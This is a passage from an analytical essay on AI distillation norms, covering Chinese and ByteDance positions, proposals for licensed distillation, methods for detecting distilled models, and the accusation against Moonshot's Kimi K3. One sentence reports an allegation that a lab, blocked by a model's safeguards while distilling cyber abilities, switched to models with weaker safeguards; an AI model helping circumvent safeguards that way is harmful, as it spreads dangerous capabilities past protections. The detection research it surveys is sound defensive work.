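The accused companies have said little. Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, noted in July that they had not responded to the American developers' accusations. Neither Alibaba nor Meituan answered Reuters in November.

The Chinese government has responded on their behalf. In July an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, told a conference in Shanghai that the fuss over distillation was mistaken and counterproductive. The day after the agencies published their advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read it and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

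The commerce ministry went further, calling the accusations groundless but also describing distillation as a common and neutral practice through which models learn from one another (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It said that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punishes Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also reports the complaint that the agencies gave no evidence.

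Conan O'Brien denied taking Kaseberg's jokes but condemned joke theft. The commerce ministry denies the distillation accusation but defends the conduct, so its response offers no support for version 2, the rule against training on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms.

Chinese officials have accepted a limit on distillation in principle. In July, American Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments, and their offer may cover very little because nobody owns most of what a distiller takes.

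All of this reflects what the Chinese government thinks, or finds useful to say. Researchers at DeepSeek and Moonshot may view their companies' actions differently.

### ByteDance says no

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, seems to have refused to distil its rivals' models even when its researchers asked to. The technology journalist Luo Yihang gave the fullest account in the Chinese outlet Guixinren in August 2026. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises it in English.

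In 2023, according to Luo, some ByteDance engineers used data from OpenAI's API in research on a smaller model. That April the company began to check how its staff used the API, and its model team then banned GPT-written text from the training data. The company later compared samples of its own models' outputs with GPT's, partly to find out whether annotators, who write and label training examples, had been using GPT to do their work.

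The rule came under pressure in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI laboratory, thought their talent and computing power were comparable to DeepSeek's, yet they had no language model that reasoned as well. DeepSeek was rumoured to have trained on American models' outputs. Some of the Seed researchers proposed adding answers from closed American models to their own training data, but the company refused.

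The second debate, around the end of 2025, was about chips. American laboratories were installing Nvidia's new Blackwell processors, which export controls keep out of China, while ByteDance had trained its well-regarded video model, Seedance 2.0, on much weaker ones. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. They said Seed could learn from a frontier model's answers which approaches worked, instead of using scarce computing power to find out. The idea gained support within the laboratory, but top management again did not approve it.

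The third and fiercest debate followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had far less money and computing power than ByteDance, but K3 was broadly comparable to the leading American models. Seed's researchers again asked to train on frontier models' outputs. This time a compromise was on offer, under which Seed would use only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers. It would need no false accounts and, depending on the licence, would face fewer legal risks.

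ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the compromise. He had told Seed several times that it could accept being behind for a while but must not distil. After a meeting at which he spoke, Seed adopted an explicit rule against distilling open-weight models, including K3, and introduced technical checks to catch violations. Its researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models.

If this is accurate, ByteDance's rule is stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic asks of it.

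### Independence or fear of Washington?

The American publication The Information was the first to report the ban, a day before Luo did. Its sources said one reason for the ban was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok had "almost zero" weight in the decision, and that Zhang wanted Seed to learn to reach the frontier by itself. The state-backed Chinese outlet The Paper also emphasised independence. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, The Paper reported that Zhang praised "long-termism and delayed gratification" over using other people's output to climb the leaderboards.

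ByteDance already had plenty to fear from Washington when it started checking its engineers' use of GPT in April 2023, a month after TikTok's chief executive faced a hostile congressional hearing. This weakens the main argument that the first ban was independent of US pressure, which is that it dates from 2023, when nobody in Washington was threatening Chinese companies over distillation.

The first ban also seems to have begun at least partly as a way to correct a breach of contract. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of developing its language model, in breach of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI called the use minimal but suspended ByteDance's account, which may be the one prominent case that Lambert remembers. ByteDance said it had removed GPT-generated data from its training data around the middle of that year. That statement is good evidence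 for Luo's dates because the company itself made it at the time.

OpenAI's terms cannot explain why Zhang turned down open-weight teachers in 2026. Fear of the US government might explain part of the decision. The White House says Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable, so a company that trained on K3 could be accused of receiving stolen goods. But that fear would not explain a ban on every rival's open-weight model, including American ones. The desire for independence explains the ban better, though both motives could easily have contributed.

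The sourcing is weak because Luo, The Information and The Paper all relied on unnamed people. The story also makes Zhang look principled at a time when ByteDance's language models were disappointing. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology companies, reported more cautiously that Zhang had told Seed it would not rely on distillation, and noted that the report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of the technique.

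Some outside evidence is consistent with ByteDance refraining from distillation. Neither Anthropic, which has accused seven Chinese developers of distillation, nor the American agencies named ByteDance. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) notes that smaller Chinese laboratories have overtaken ByteDance's best models, as we would expect if refraining has held it back. But a laboratory can fall behind for many reasons, and one that distills carefully might escape notice.

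Even if every detail is true, ByteDance's restraint is weak evidence of a norm. The reported reasons concern ByteDance's own progress, not any wrong to Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer that refrains for such reasons may not mind when others distil one another's models. Zhang is not reported to have asked other developers to follow the rule or proposed punishing those that break it.

The three debates also show how distillation by others weakens restraint. Seed's researchers reopened the question when a competitor pulled ahead. In the first debate, they asked directly why ByteDance should hold back if others did not. According to Luo, the rule survived because one man with the power to impose it would not change his mind.

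### The case for distilling through the front door

Some influential Americans do not want developers to refrain from distillation. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, the best-known startup investor. When asked about Chinese distillation a few days after the agencies' advisory, he said, "I would do nothing," and suggested an "American distillation regime" instead. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reproduces much of what he told CNBC and TechCrunch.

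Tan wants small American developers to train open-weight models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other closed models, so that customers have alternatives to Chinese ones. He thinks these developers should be able to open accounts in their own names, rather than use stolen credentials, and train on the outputs they pay for. He thinks AI companies overreach when they tell customers how to use those outputs, especially since the companies did not ask permission for much of what they trained on. He most fears that a single company will have the best researchers and the most capital and leave everyone else behind.

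Tan also wants frontier companies to keep charging enough of a premium to stay in business, and admits that this is "a tightrope". This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the best open-weight models are already only about four months behind, and legal distillation would presumably bring them closer. Customers would then have less reason to pay extra, and the frontier companies would have less money to build the next model to distill from. Tan also has an interest in the outcome, since Y Combinator's startups would benefit from cheaper models.

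Sequoia Capital, another large investor, has a proposal that deals with this problem better. Frontier developers would sell verified Western companies the right to train on their outputs. Access could be audited, lag behind the newest models, and cover only certain capabilities, excluding the most sensitive biological and cyber ones. A developer could set a price that offset some of the sales it expected to lose. Sequoia suggests that if no developer wanted to sell, the government might eventually make access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

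Sequoia's plan still requires a developer to get permission to train on a rival's outputs, and it keeps version 2. Tan wants to drop version 2 and keep version 3.

### Who supports which version?

In July 2026 more than twenty companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They included Microsoft, Meta, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, which call for targeted legal and commercial remedies. OpenAI also signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

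It is odd that OpenAI and Y Combinator signed the same letter, since OpenAI's terms forbid what Tan recommends. Both could probably sign because of the word "unlawful", which Tan can read as meaning stolen credentials and false identities, while OpenAI can read it as including breaches of its terms. The position they clearly share is close to version 3. Lambert and Sokhansanj reach a similar position, though neither wants to protect the frontier companies' market.

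Version 2 has narrower support. OpenAI and Anthropic write it into their contracts, and the US government invokes it against foreigners. But xAI has admitted to distilling OpenAI's models, Ai2 has learned from closed models, and if Lambert is right, most startups have too. Some of them may have had permission or may not have been building competitors. Still, version 2 looks much more like a rule that owners of closed models want others to follow than one that developers expect of each other.

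ByteDance reportedly follows version 1, while Nvidia and Thinking Machines openly do what it forbids. Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and the White House have all expressed the concern behind version 4, the rule against copying dangerous capabilities without their safeguards. Not everyone seems to share that concern. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu set out to distil American models' cyber abilities, and that when Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu's staff switched to models they thought had weaker safeguards.

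Version 3 therefore has the broadest support, but most of that support comes from companies that lose little by following it. An American startup can obey version 3 and still train on Claude's answers, because it can open an account in its own name. The rule restricts Chinese developers most, because they cannot open Claude accounts at all if they obey it, and they have also done the least to show that they accept it.

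## Can anyone prove that a model was distilled?

Distillation rarely leaves evidence that is easy to compare with the original. A student model generates its own wording, so people who use both it and the model it was distilled from may notice a resemblance but will seldom find a copied passage. By contrast, a comedian can recognise a stolen joke because she has heard the original, and the chef who exposed Interlude had two sets of photographs to compare.

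An accuser has to rely on other evidence. The company that owns the teacher has records of who bought its answers, which show that somebody collected them, but outsiders cannot check those records. Anyone with access to the finished student can test it for signs of the teacher, which shows, at best, that the student learned from the teacher's answers. An accuser needs to show both the collection and the learning to prove a breach of version 2, the rule about terms of service. The records may be enough for version 3, which forbids false identities.

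### What the provider sees

A provider can see who pays for an account, where its requests come from and what they contain. Anthropic relied on such records for the accusations it made in February.

Such records can be strong evidence, but only Anthropic, the accuser, holds them. It has good reasons not to publish them, since they contain customers' conversations and would help distillers learn how to avoid detection. The records also don't show what happens to answers after they leave Anthropic's servers. A reseller's accounts may serve thousands of programmers who simply want to use Claude, and Anthropic has to infer which of the answers ended up in somebody's training data. An independent auditor could check the records in confidence, but would still have to make the same inference.

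### Asking a model who it is

The simplest test of a finished model is to ask its name. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a study on the online forum LessWrong, tested 190 models with short identity questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Claude models sometimes called themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, and an OpenAI model, asked in Chinese, replied that Anthropic had developed it. If every wrong name proved distillation, most of the industry would have distilled other companies' models, including the companies that make the main accusations.

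When a model keeps giving the same wrong name, that is some evidence that it learned from another model's text. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Ai2's Olmo models were similarly consistent in claiming to be ChatGPT, and Ai2 openly trains on other models' outputs. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 misnamed itself in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen names, so it probably has no settled identity.

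It is weak evidence of how much text the developer used, though. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and threw out any answer that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then trained open-weight models on the rest. Many of these models began to call themselves GPT or Claude anyway, apparently because they had picked up the original model's way of writing. A thousand answers is far fewer than the millions Anthropic alleges, and a developer could easily get a thousand from a public dataset.

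### Do similar answers prove anything?

Two models can agree because one was distilled from the other or because both are right. Amplifying asked Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to choose software tools for programming projects. Any two models made the same first choice 59 to 63% of the time when given the same English prompt and project. The two Chinese models agreed with Claude about as often as with each other. That could mean that both were trained on Claude's outputs, or that all three were trained on the same programming advice.

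Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that similarity is a poor test of distillation. They trained small models, each on answers from one of three teachers, kept the 19 students that improved, and tried to identify each student's teacher from a list of four. Counting the phrases that a student shared with each candidate identified the right teacher for 9 of the 19. Picking the candidate whose text the student predicted best was right for only 2, worse than guessing.

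### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Prediction fails as a test because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat and colleagues get around this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, from before the suspected distillation. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect answers to a set of public questions from every candidate teacher.
2. Measure how surprising the student finds each answer, token by token. Call the average surprise $\ell_S$.
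3. Measure the same thing for the earlier version, $\ell_R$.
4. Give each teacher the score $\ell_R - \ell_S$, averaged over its answers, and pick the teacher with the highest score.

In an invented example, the student's average surprise is 1.4 for Claude's answers and 1.6 for those of DeepSeek's R1, and its earlier version scored 1.5 for Claude and 2.0 for R1. R1 is the better suspect because the student's surprise fell by 0.4 for R1's answers and only 0.1 for Claude's, even though it is still lower for Claude's.

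This method found the right teacher for all 19 students. It also picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for seven public models whose makers had said they used R1's outputs for training. In another experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

A real accuser doesn't know whether the model had a teacher, or whether that teacher is on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a second test, which identifies a teacher only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by a clear margin on two separate sets of questions. They ran it with the true teacher on the list, and again without it to see whether the test would identify another model instead.

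| Students tested | Right teacher found | Wrong teacher named after removing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experimental students, familiar teachers | 13 | 0 |
| 19 experimental students, unfamiliar teacher | 13 | 5 |
| 7 public models trained on R1 | 6 | 0 |

A teacher is "familiar" here if the researchers had used its other students to set the margin. The test named the wrong teacher for five of the 19 students of unfamiliar teachers. That is a poor record, and a new frontier model would usually be unfamiliar. The test was right about all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of a Llama model that does not. Every student in these trials was distilled from some teacher, so the last column shows how often the test named the wrong one, not how often it would produce a false accusation against a developer that had never distilled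 anything.

A bigger problem is that the method works poorly when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, the method got none of the seven public models right. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from outsiders, so the test is weakest for the companies that have complained most about distillation. It also assumes that the developer used only one teacher, that it trained on that teacher's answers in the last stage, and that a suitable earlier version of the developer's model is available for comparison.

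The results for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, show what can happen without a suitable earlier version. The researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and the top suspects were DeepSeek's R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ, both made by Chinese rivals of OpenAI. GPT-OSS and R1 may resemble each other because both learned from OpenAI's o1, rather than because OpenAI distilled R1. R1 showed signs of learning from o1, including a tendency to use the unusual typographic characters common in o1's output. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

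### A hidden trace in the teacher's answers

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation much easier to test for by preparing in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a faint statistical pattern in the teacher's answers that a student model picks up in training.

The pattern depends on a secret key. Before the teacher chooses each token, the software uses the key and the two preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then nudges the teacher towards green. Older methods nudged all green tokens equally, which made the text worse. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in for the student to work out which nudges a student is likely to learn, and they mainly nudge tokens that were already plausible.

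To test a suspect, the owner gives it *n* pieces of text and measures *g*, the average share of green tokens among its next choices. A model that has never encountered the pattern should average one half, because the key divides the vocabulary at random. The probability *p* that such a model would score as high as *g* by luck is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

With 10,000 pieces of text, the formula gives 0.14 for a green share of 51%, so that share could easily be luck. For a share of 52%, it gives about 0.0003, or one chance in 3,000. The owner can therefore detect a very slight preference if they can ask enough questions.

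Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on fingerprinted answers to school maths problems and 100 on ordinary answers. In the most realistic setting, where the teacher's owner cannot see the student's weights and has guessed its design wrongly, the test caught 55% of the fingerprinted students without flagging any of the ordinary ones. The older method caught 24%. But at the fingerprint strength used in this trial, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. No company would give all its customers answers that much worse. Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the answers that go to suspicious accounts, but the fingerprint gets harder to detect as ordinary answers make up more of the student's training data.

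They worked with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and students of about 3 billion, far smaller than frontier models. *How to catch a distilled model* tried a different fingerprint on one small student and got a weaker result. The trace was clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the student learned from text alone, as an API customer's student would, the result missed the paper's strict threshold but would have passed the usual 5% standard.

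If outsiders could trust the key, a fingerprint could still come closest to showing copying as plainly as two photographs side by side. Publishing the key makes the fingerprint useless for the future, but an owner who keeps it secret could have tried thousands of keys on a rival's model until one fit. The owner could solve both problems by depositing the key with a third party in advance and letting that party run the test.

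### How a good test accuses innocent developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 200 models on the market were secretly distilled from Claude. Someone tests all 200 with a method that catches 55% of distilled models and wrongly flags 3% of the others. (Xu and colleagues had no false alarms in 100 trials, but a method with a true rate of 3% would get that result about one time in twenty.) On average, the test would flag 11 distilled models and 5.4 of the others, so about a third of the flagged models would not have been distilled from Claude.

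A much smaller share of accusations is false if the accuser tests only models that are already under suspicion. If half of those models were distilled, about one accusation in twenty is false. This is a good reason to use account records to choose which models to test, instead of testing every model and announcing the positive results.

An accuser can also reduce false alarms by demanding stronger statistical evidence, but that only rules out luck. It doesn't help a developer whose model really did learn from Claude's text without the developer ever having set out to distil Claude. This can happen in several ways:

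- **The web.** People post chatbots' answers everywhere, and developers collect them along with everything else.
- **Open datasets.** Researchers and hobbyists publish collections of model outputs, sometimes without saying where they came from.
- **Contractors.** A developer may pay people to write training examples and get text that they copied from a chatbot, which is what ByteDance was checking for when it compared its models' outputs with GPT's.
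- **Chains of models.** A developer may learn from an open-weight model whose maker had distilled Claude.

How innocent these cases are depends on the norm. Knowingly using a public dataset of Claude's answers would break version 1 but not version 3. Tests on the finished model cannot distinguish these cases from a deliberate campaign, because they detect the teacher's influence but not how it reached the student. A fingerprint that appears only in answers to suspicious accounts comes closest to making that distinction, since it would at least connect the student to those accounts.

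### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding, and that Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. On 22 July, Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026), he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked him. The Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded."

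Kratsios published no evidence, so people looked for their own. They most often repeated the claim that K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) gives this figure without a source. It appears to come from a test by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which K3 reportedly called itself Claude in 7 of 48 samples (14.6%). Qwen and GPT models never did so in 48 samples each.

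The comparison with Qwen and GPT is useful, but the percentage isn't. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a separate study, notes that most of Greenblatt's positive results came from one phrasing of the question, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different percentage. The study's own tests gave 4 positive results out of 10 on 17 July and none out of 40 three days later. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers in between. Moonshot would have had reason to fix an embarrassing error whether or not it had distilled Claude.

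Greenblatt also found that when he wrote the beginning of K3's reply, K3 completed it with dated technical names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models do not use for themselves. Developers see these names when they use the API, so K3 probably learned from records of API traffic with the model's name attached. Those records could have come from Moonshot's own accounts, a reseller or a public dataset.

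None of this evidence points specifically to Fable. The technical name belongs to a Claude model from November 2025. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users caught K3's predecessor, K2.5, calling itself Claude in January 2026, months before Fable came out. K3 could have inherited the habit from older training data. Other clues point away from Claude altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of one set of tests, while K3 did so in 11%. Greenblatt thought that K3's hidden reasoning read more like OpenAI's.

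### Was there enough time?

According to ignacyr, Moonshot replied that Fable 5 and K3 were released only 37 days apart, too little time to train a state-of-the-art model. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, thought there had been even less time. He told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3's release. SiliconANGLE mentions that officials had recently kept Anthropic from releasing Fable over security concerns, which may explain why the two accounts date Fable's release differently.

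The timing is good evidence that K3 doesn't owe most of its ability to Fable, because nobody gathers the data, trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch and releases it in five weeks. But Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development" of K3. Moonshot could have trained most of K3 by June and then used Fable's answers or grades in the final stages, which can be done in five weeks and might be possible in two.

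Lambert also questions how much distillation explains. He argued that if training on a stronger model's answers were enough, everyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and they have not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts both points in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly explains some of K3's improvement but nowhere near all of it, and he attributes much of the improvement to K3's size. By one preliminary estimate, K3 was exactly where the trend in Chinese models predicted. Mowshowitz's view seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence, although the evidence for distillation from Claude in general is much better than the evidence for distillation from Fable.

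### What nobody published

The White House did not say how many exchanges Moonshot had with Fable, when they took place, which accounts Moonshot used or what it did with the answers. The White House's claim about an internal platform could hardly have come from Anthropic's account records alone. If the evidence came from intelligence sources, the government had a reason to keep it secret, but outsiders could not judge the claim without it.

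In its September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of a campaign between May and July, which covers the last months of K3's development. The timing makes the accusation more plausible, but the report again relies on records that only Anthropic can see.

The public tests could not settle this either. Once Moonshot released K3's weights, anyone with enough computing power could use Rawat and colleagues' method to compare K3 with an earlier Kimi model. But the earlier models may have learned from Claude too, and outsiders do not have the full reasoning traces that made the method work. Anthropic has Claude's traces and could run a better test, but its rivals would have to take its word for the result. The most direct evidence is K3's training data, which Moonshot could show to an auditor that both companies trust.

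## Can AI developers punish one that distills?

Proof of distillation deters nobody if the distiller loses nothing as a result. Comedians stop recommending a joke thief for jobs, and chefs stop sharing recipes with colleagues they distrust. The people a distiller deals with could withhold their respect, labour, business, money, security information or access to their models. Withholding most of these has drawbacks, often for somebody other than the developer whose model the distiller copied.

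### Respect and recruits

Contempt is the easiest punishment to impose, but it works only if people believe the accusation. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some praised K3's technical innovations. Reporters choose whom to quote, so we can't infer from this what most researchers thought.

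Rumours that K3 was distilled had begun before the White House spoke. The Chinese reporter 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, describes how two people at rival American companies reacted. Elon Musk called K3's test results "Impressive". Dean Ball, who leads work on "strategic futures" at OpenAI, attacked K3 on the grounds that open-weight models reduce what frontier models can earn, but he accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

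Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its new architecture. His denial suggests that distillation carries some stigma, though a company facing possible sanctions would want to deny the charge anyway.

A researcher who shunned Moonshot would also lose the chance to learn from the model weights and the reports on its methods that it publishes.

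Recruits could do more damage by refusing to join, since a frontier laboratory depends on a small number of very skilled people. But a researcher who turns down a job in protest bears the whole burden, and the employer may never learn the reason. The little evidence available suggests that researchers may favour distillation. According to Luo Yihang, researchers at ByteDance repeatedly asked to distil rival models, and management refused. If these researchers are typical, a laboratory is more likely to lose talented people by forbidding distillation than by practising it.

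### xAI after Musk's admission

xAI should be the easiest case to punish, because Musk testified in April 2026 that it had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Nobody had to analyse account records or test Grok for traces of GPT. But Musk and OpenAI were already fighting in court, so OpenAI had little goodwill left to withdraw.

The clearest later sign of xAI's standing is the American security agencies' September advisory, which treated xAI as a victim of Chinese distillation. The advisory was about Chinese companies, so the agencies had no particular reason to mention what xAI had done to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have closed xAI's accounts without announcing it, which would have hurt xAI without warning anyone else.

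### Do American customers care?

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' popularity to low prices, the freedom to customise them, and performance close to that of the leading American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details for three companies:

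- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. An assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash**, the food delivery company, had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's.

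Anysphere released Composer 2 in March, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude only a month earlier, so Anysphere had probably already chosen Moonshot's model as its base when it heard the accusation. The public didn't learn which model Anysphere had used until an independent developer identified it. Anysphere may have found the connection to Moonshot embarrassing, but any company that wants customers to see it as a serious model developer has a reason not to advertise that it built on another company's model.

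A customer who boycotts a distiller has to pay more or accept a worse product. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

The boycott might not hurt the distiller. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, because anyone can download the weights for free. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, Alibaba would lose a prestigious user but no licence fee. This may change. The committee chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and those users would then have payments to withhold.

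The three companies are not a representative sample, but broader figures show the same trend. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' payments. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Those platforms also serve American open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate corporate AI spending.

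None of this shows that buyers approve of distillation, since some may doubt the accusations and others may never have heard them. A better test would compare two equally cheap and capable models, only one of which was allegedly distilled. But buyers seem to care much more about price than about how a developer got its training data. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If companies won't pay more for their own security, they are unlikely to do so to protect Anthropic's income.

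Distillation also makes the problem worse by lowering the distiller's costs, because the distiller can pass some of the savings on to customers as lower prices. Customers then benefit from the breach, much as a comedy audience enjoys a stolen joke.

Suppliers have also kept trading with Chinese laboratories. The committee chairs cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to these laboratories, though the chairs do not confirm the figure.

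The chairs want a standard for disclosing which model a product contains, which would at least let customers know which developer they were supporting. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bills that would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. If the bills pass, American companies will have a commercial reason to avoid Moonshot, but that reason will come from the government and apply whether or not Moonshot has distilled anything.

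### Moonshot's year

Moonshot faced public accusations in February, July and September 2026. Its business grew quickly for most of that time.

| 2026 | Accusations | Moonshot's business |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports 3.4 million exchanges with Claude | |
| March | | Annual recurring revenue passes $100 million |
| May | | It passes $200 million |
| June | | It passes $300 million; Moonshot seeks funds at a $30 billion valuation |
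| July | The White House says Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 | Before the accusation, demand for K3 nears capacity and Moonshot pauses new consumer subscriptions |
| August | | Moonshot reportedly seeks funds at a $50 billion valuation |
| September | Security agencies and Anthropic accuse Moonshot again | |
| October | | Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro |

Annual recurring revenue is what a company would earn in a year if its current subscriptions and contracts continued. The figures come from 钛媒体's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*, which cites an unnamed source. 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*, adds that Moonshot gave the latest figure to investors while raising money, when it had an incentive to look successful.

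Moonshot is more exposed to a boycott than Alibaba is in the Airbnb case. More than 70% of Moonshot's revenue came from its API, and Huang said its overseas paying users had grown by 400%. Foreign customers could have punished Moonshot by leaving, but large numbers of new ones signed up in the months after Anthropic's accusation. Moonshot might have grown faster without the accusation, but any loss was small compared with the gain from having a good, cheap model.

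Investors did not seem put off by the February accusation either. In June, TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) reported that Moonshot's valuation had grown sixfold in six months. Moonshot then raised $3.5 billion, after originally seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

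Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, reported that the round had closed just before the White House made its accusation, so the result doesn't show that investors disregarded the accusation. Moonshot's attempt to raise more at $50 billion is better evidence of its own confidence than of investors' willingness to pay, since a company can ask for any price. An investor who refuses on principle gives up a share in one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry, and another investor will probably take it.

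Moonshot's products did not visibly suffer. When the company announced K3.1 Pro in October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's best open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Comedians enforce their rules through gossip, and the leading AI developers could do something similar through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Those six did not include xAI or any of the accused Chinese developers.

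The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief on distillation is partly meant to help developers and others "develop shared norms around responsible model use". It describes how distillers collect reasoning traces, grades and other training data, and which abilities they most often want, such as mathematics and coding. But it proposes no penalty for a company that distills. According to the brief, honest customers use all the same methods, which makes distillation hard to detect.

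The Forum's members had already agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic shares technical signs of suspected distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. If OpenAI learns what a campaign against Claude looks like, it can watch for the same thing on its own servers. Sharing therefore makes a developer that distills more likely to be discovered, but being discovered is not in itself a punishment.

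The Forum could punish a member by withholding these warnings. The other members would lose that company's warnings in return, and distillers would have an easier target. The threat would not deter Moonshot or DeepSeek, which never received the warnings. Chefs can punish a colleague by excluding him from their exchange because he was already part of it.

### When a boycott breaks the law

A joint boycott would be a much heavier punishment. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to serve an American startup that had distilled any of their models, the startup would lose its three best sources of outputs to train on. But an agreement among competitors not to deal with a company can violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

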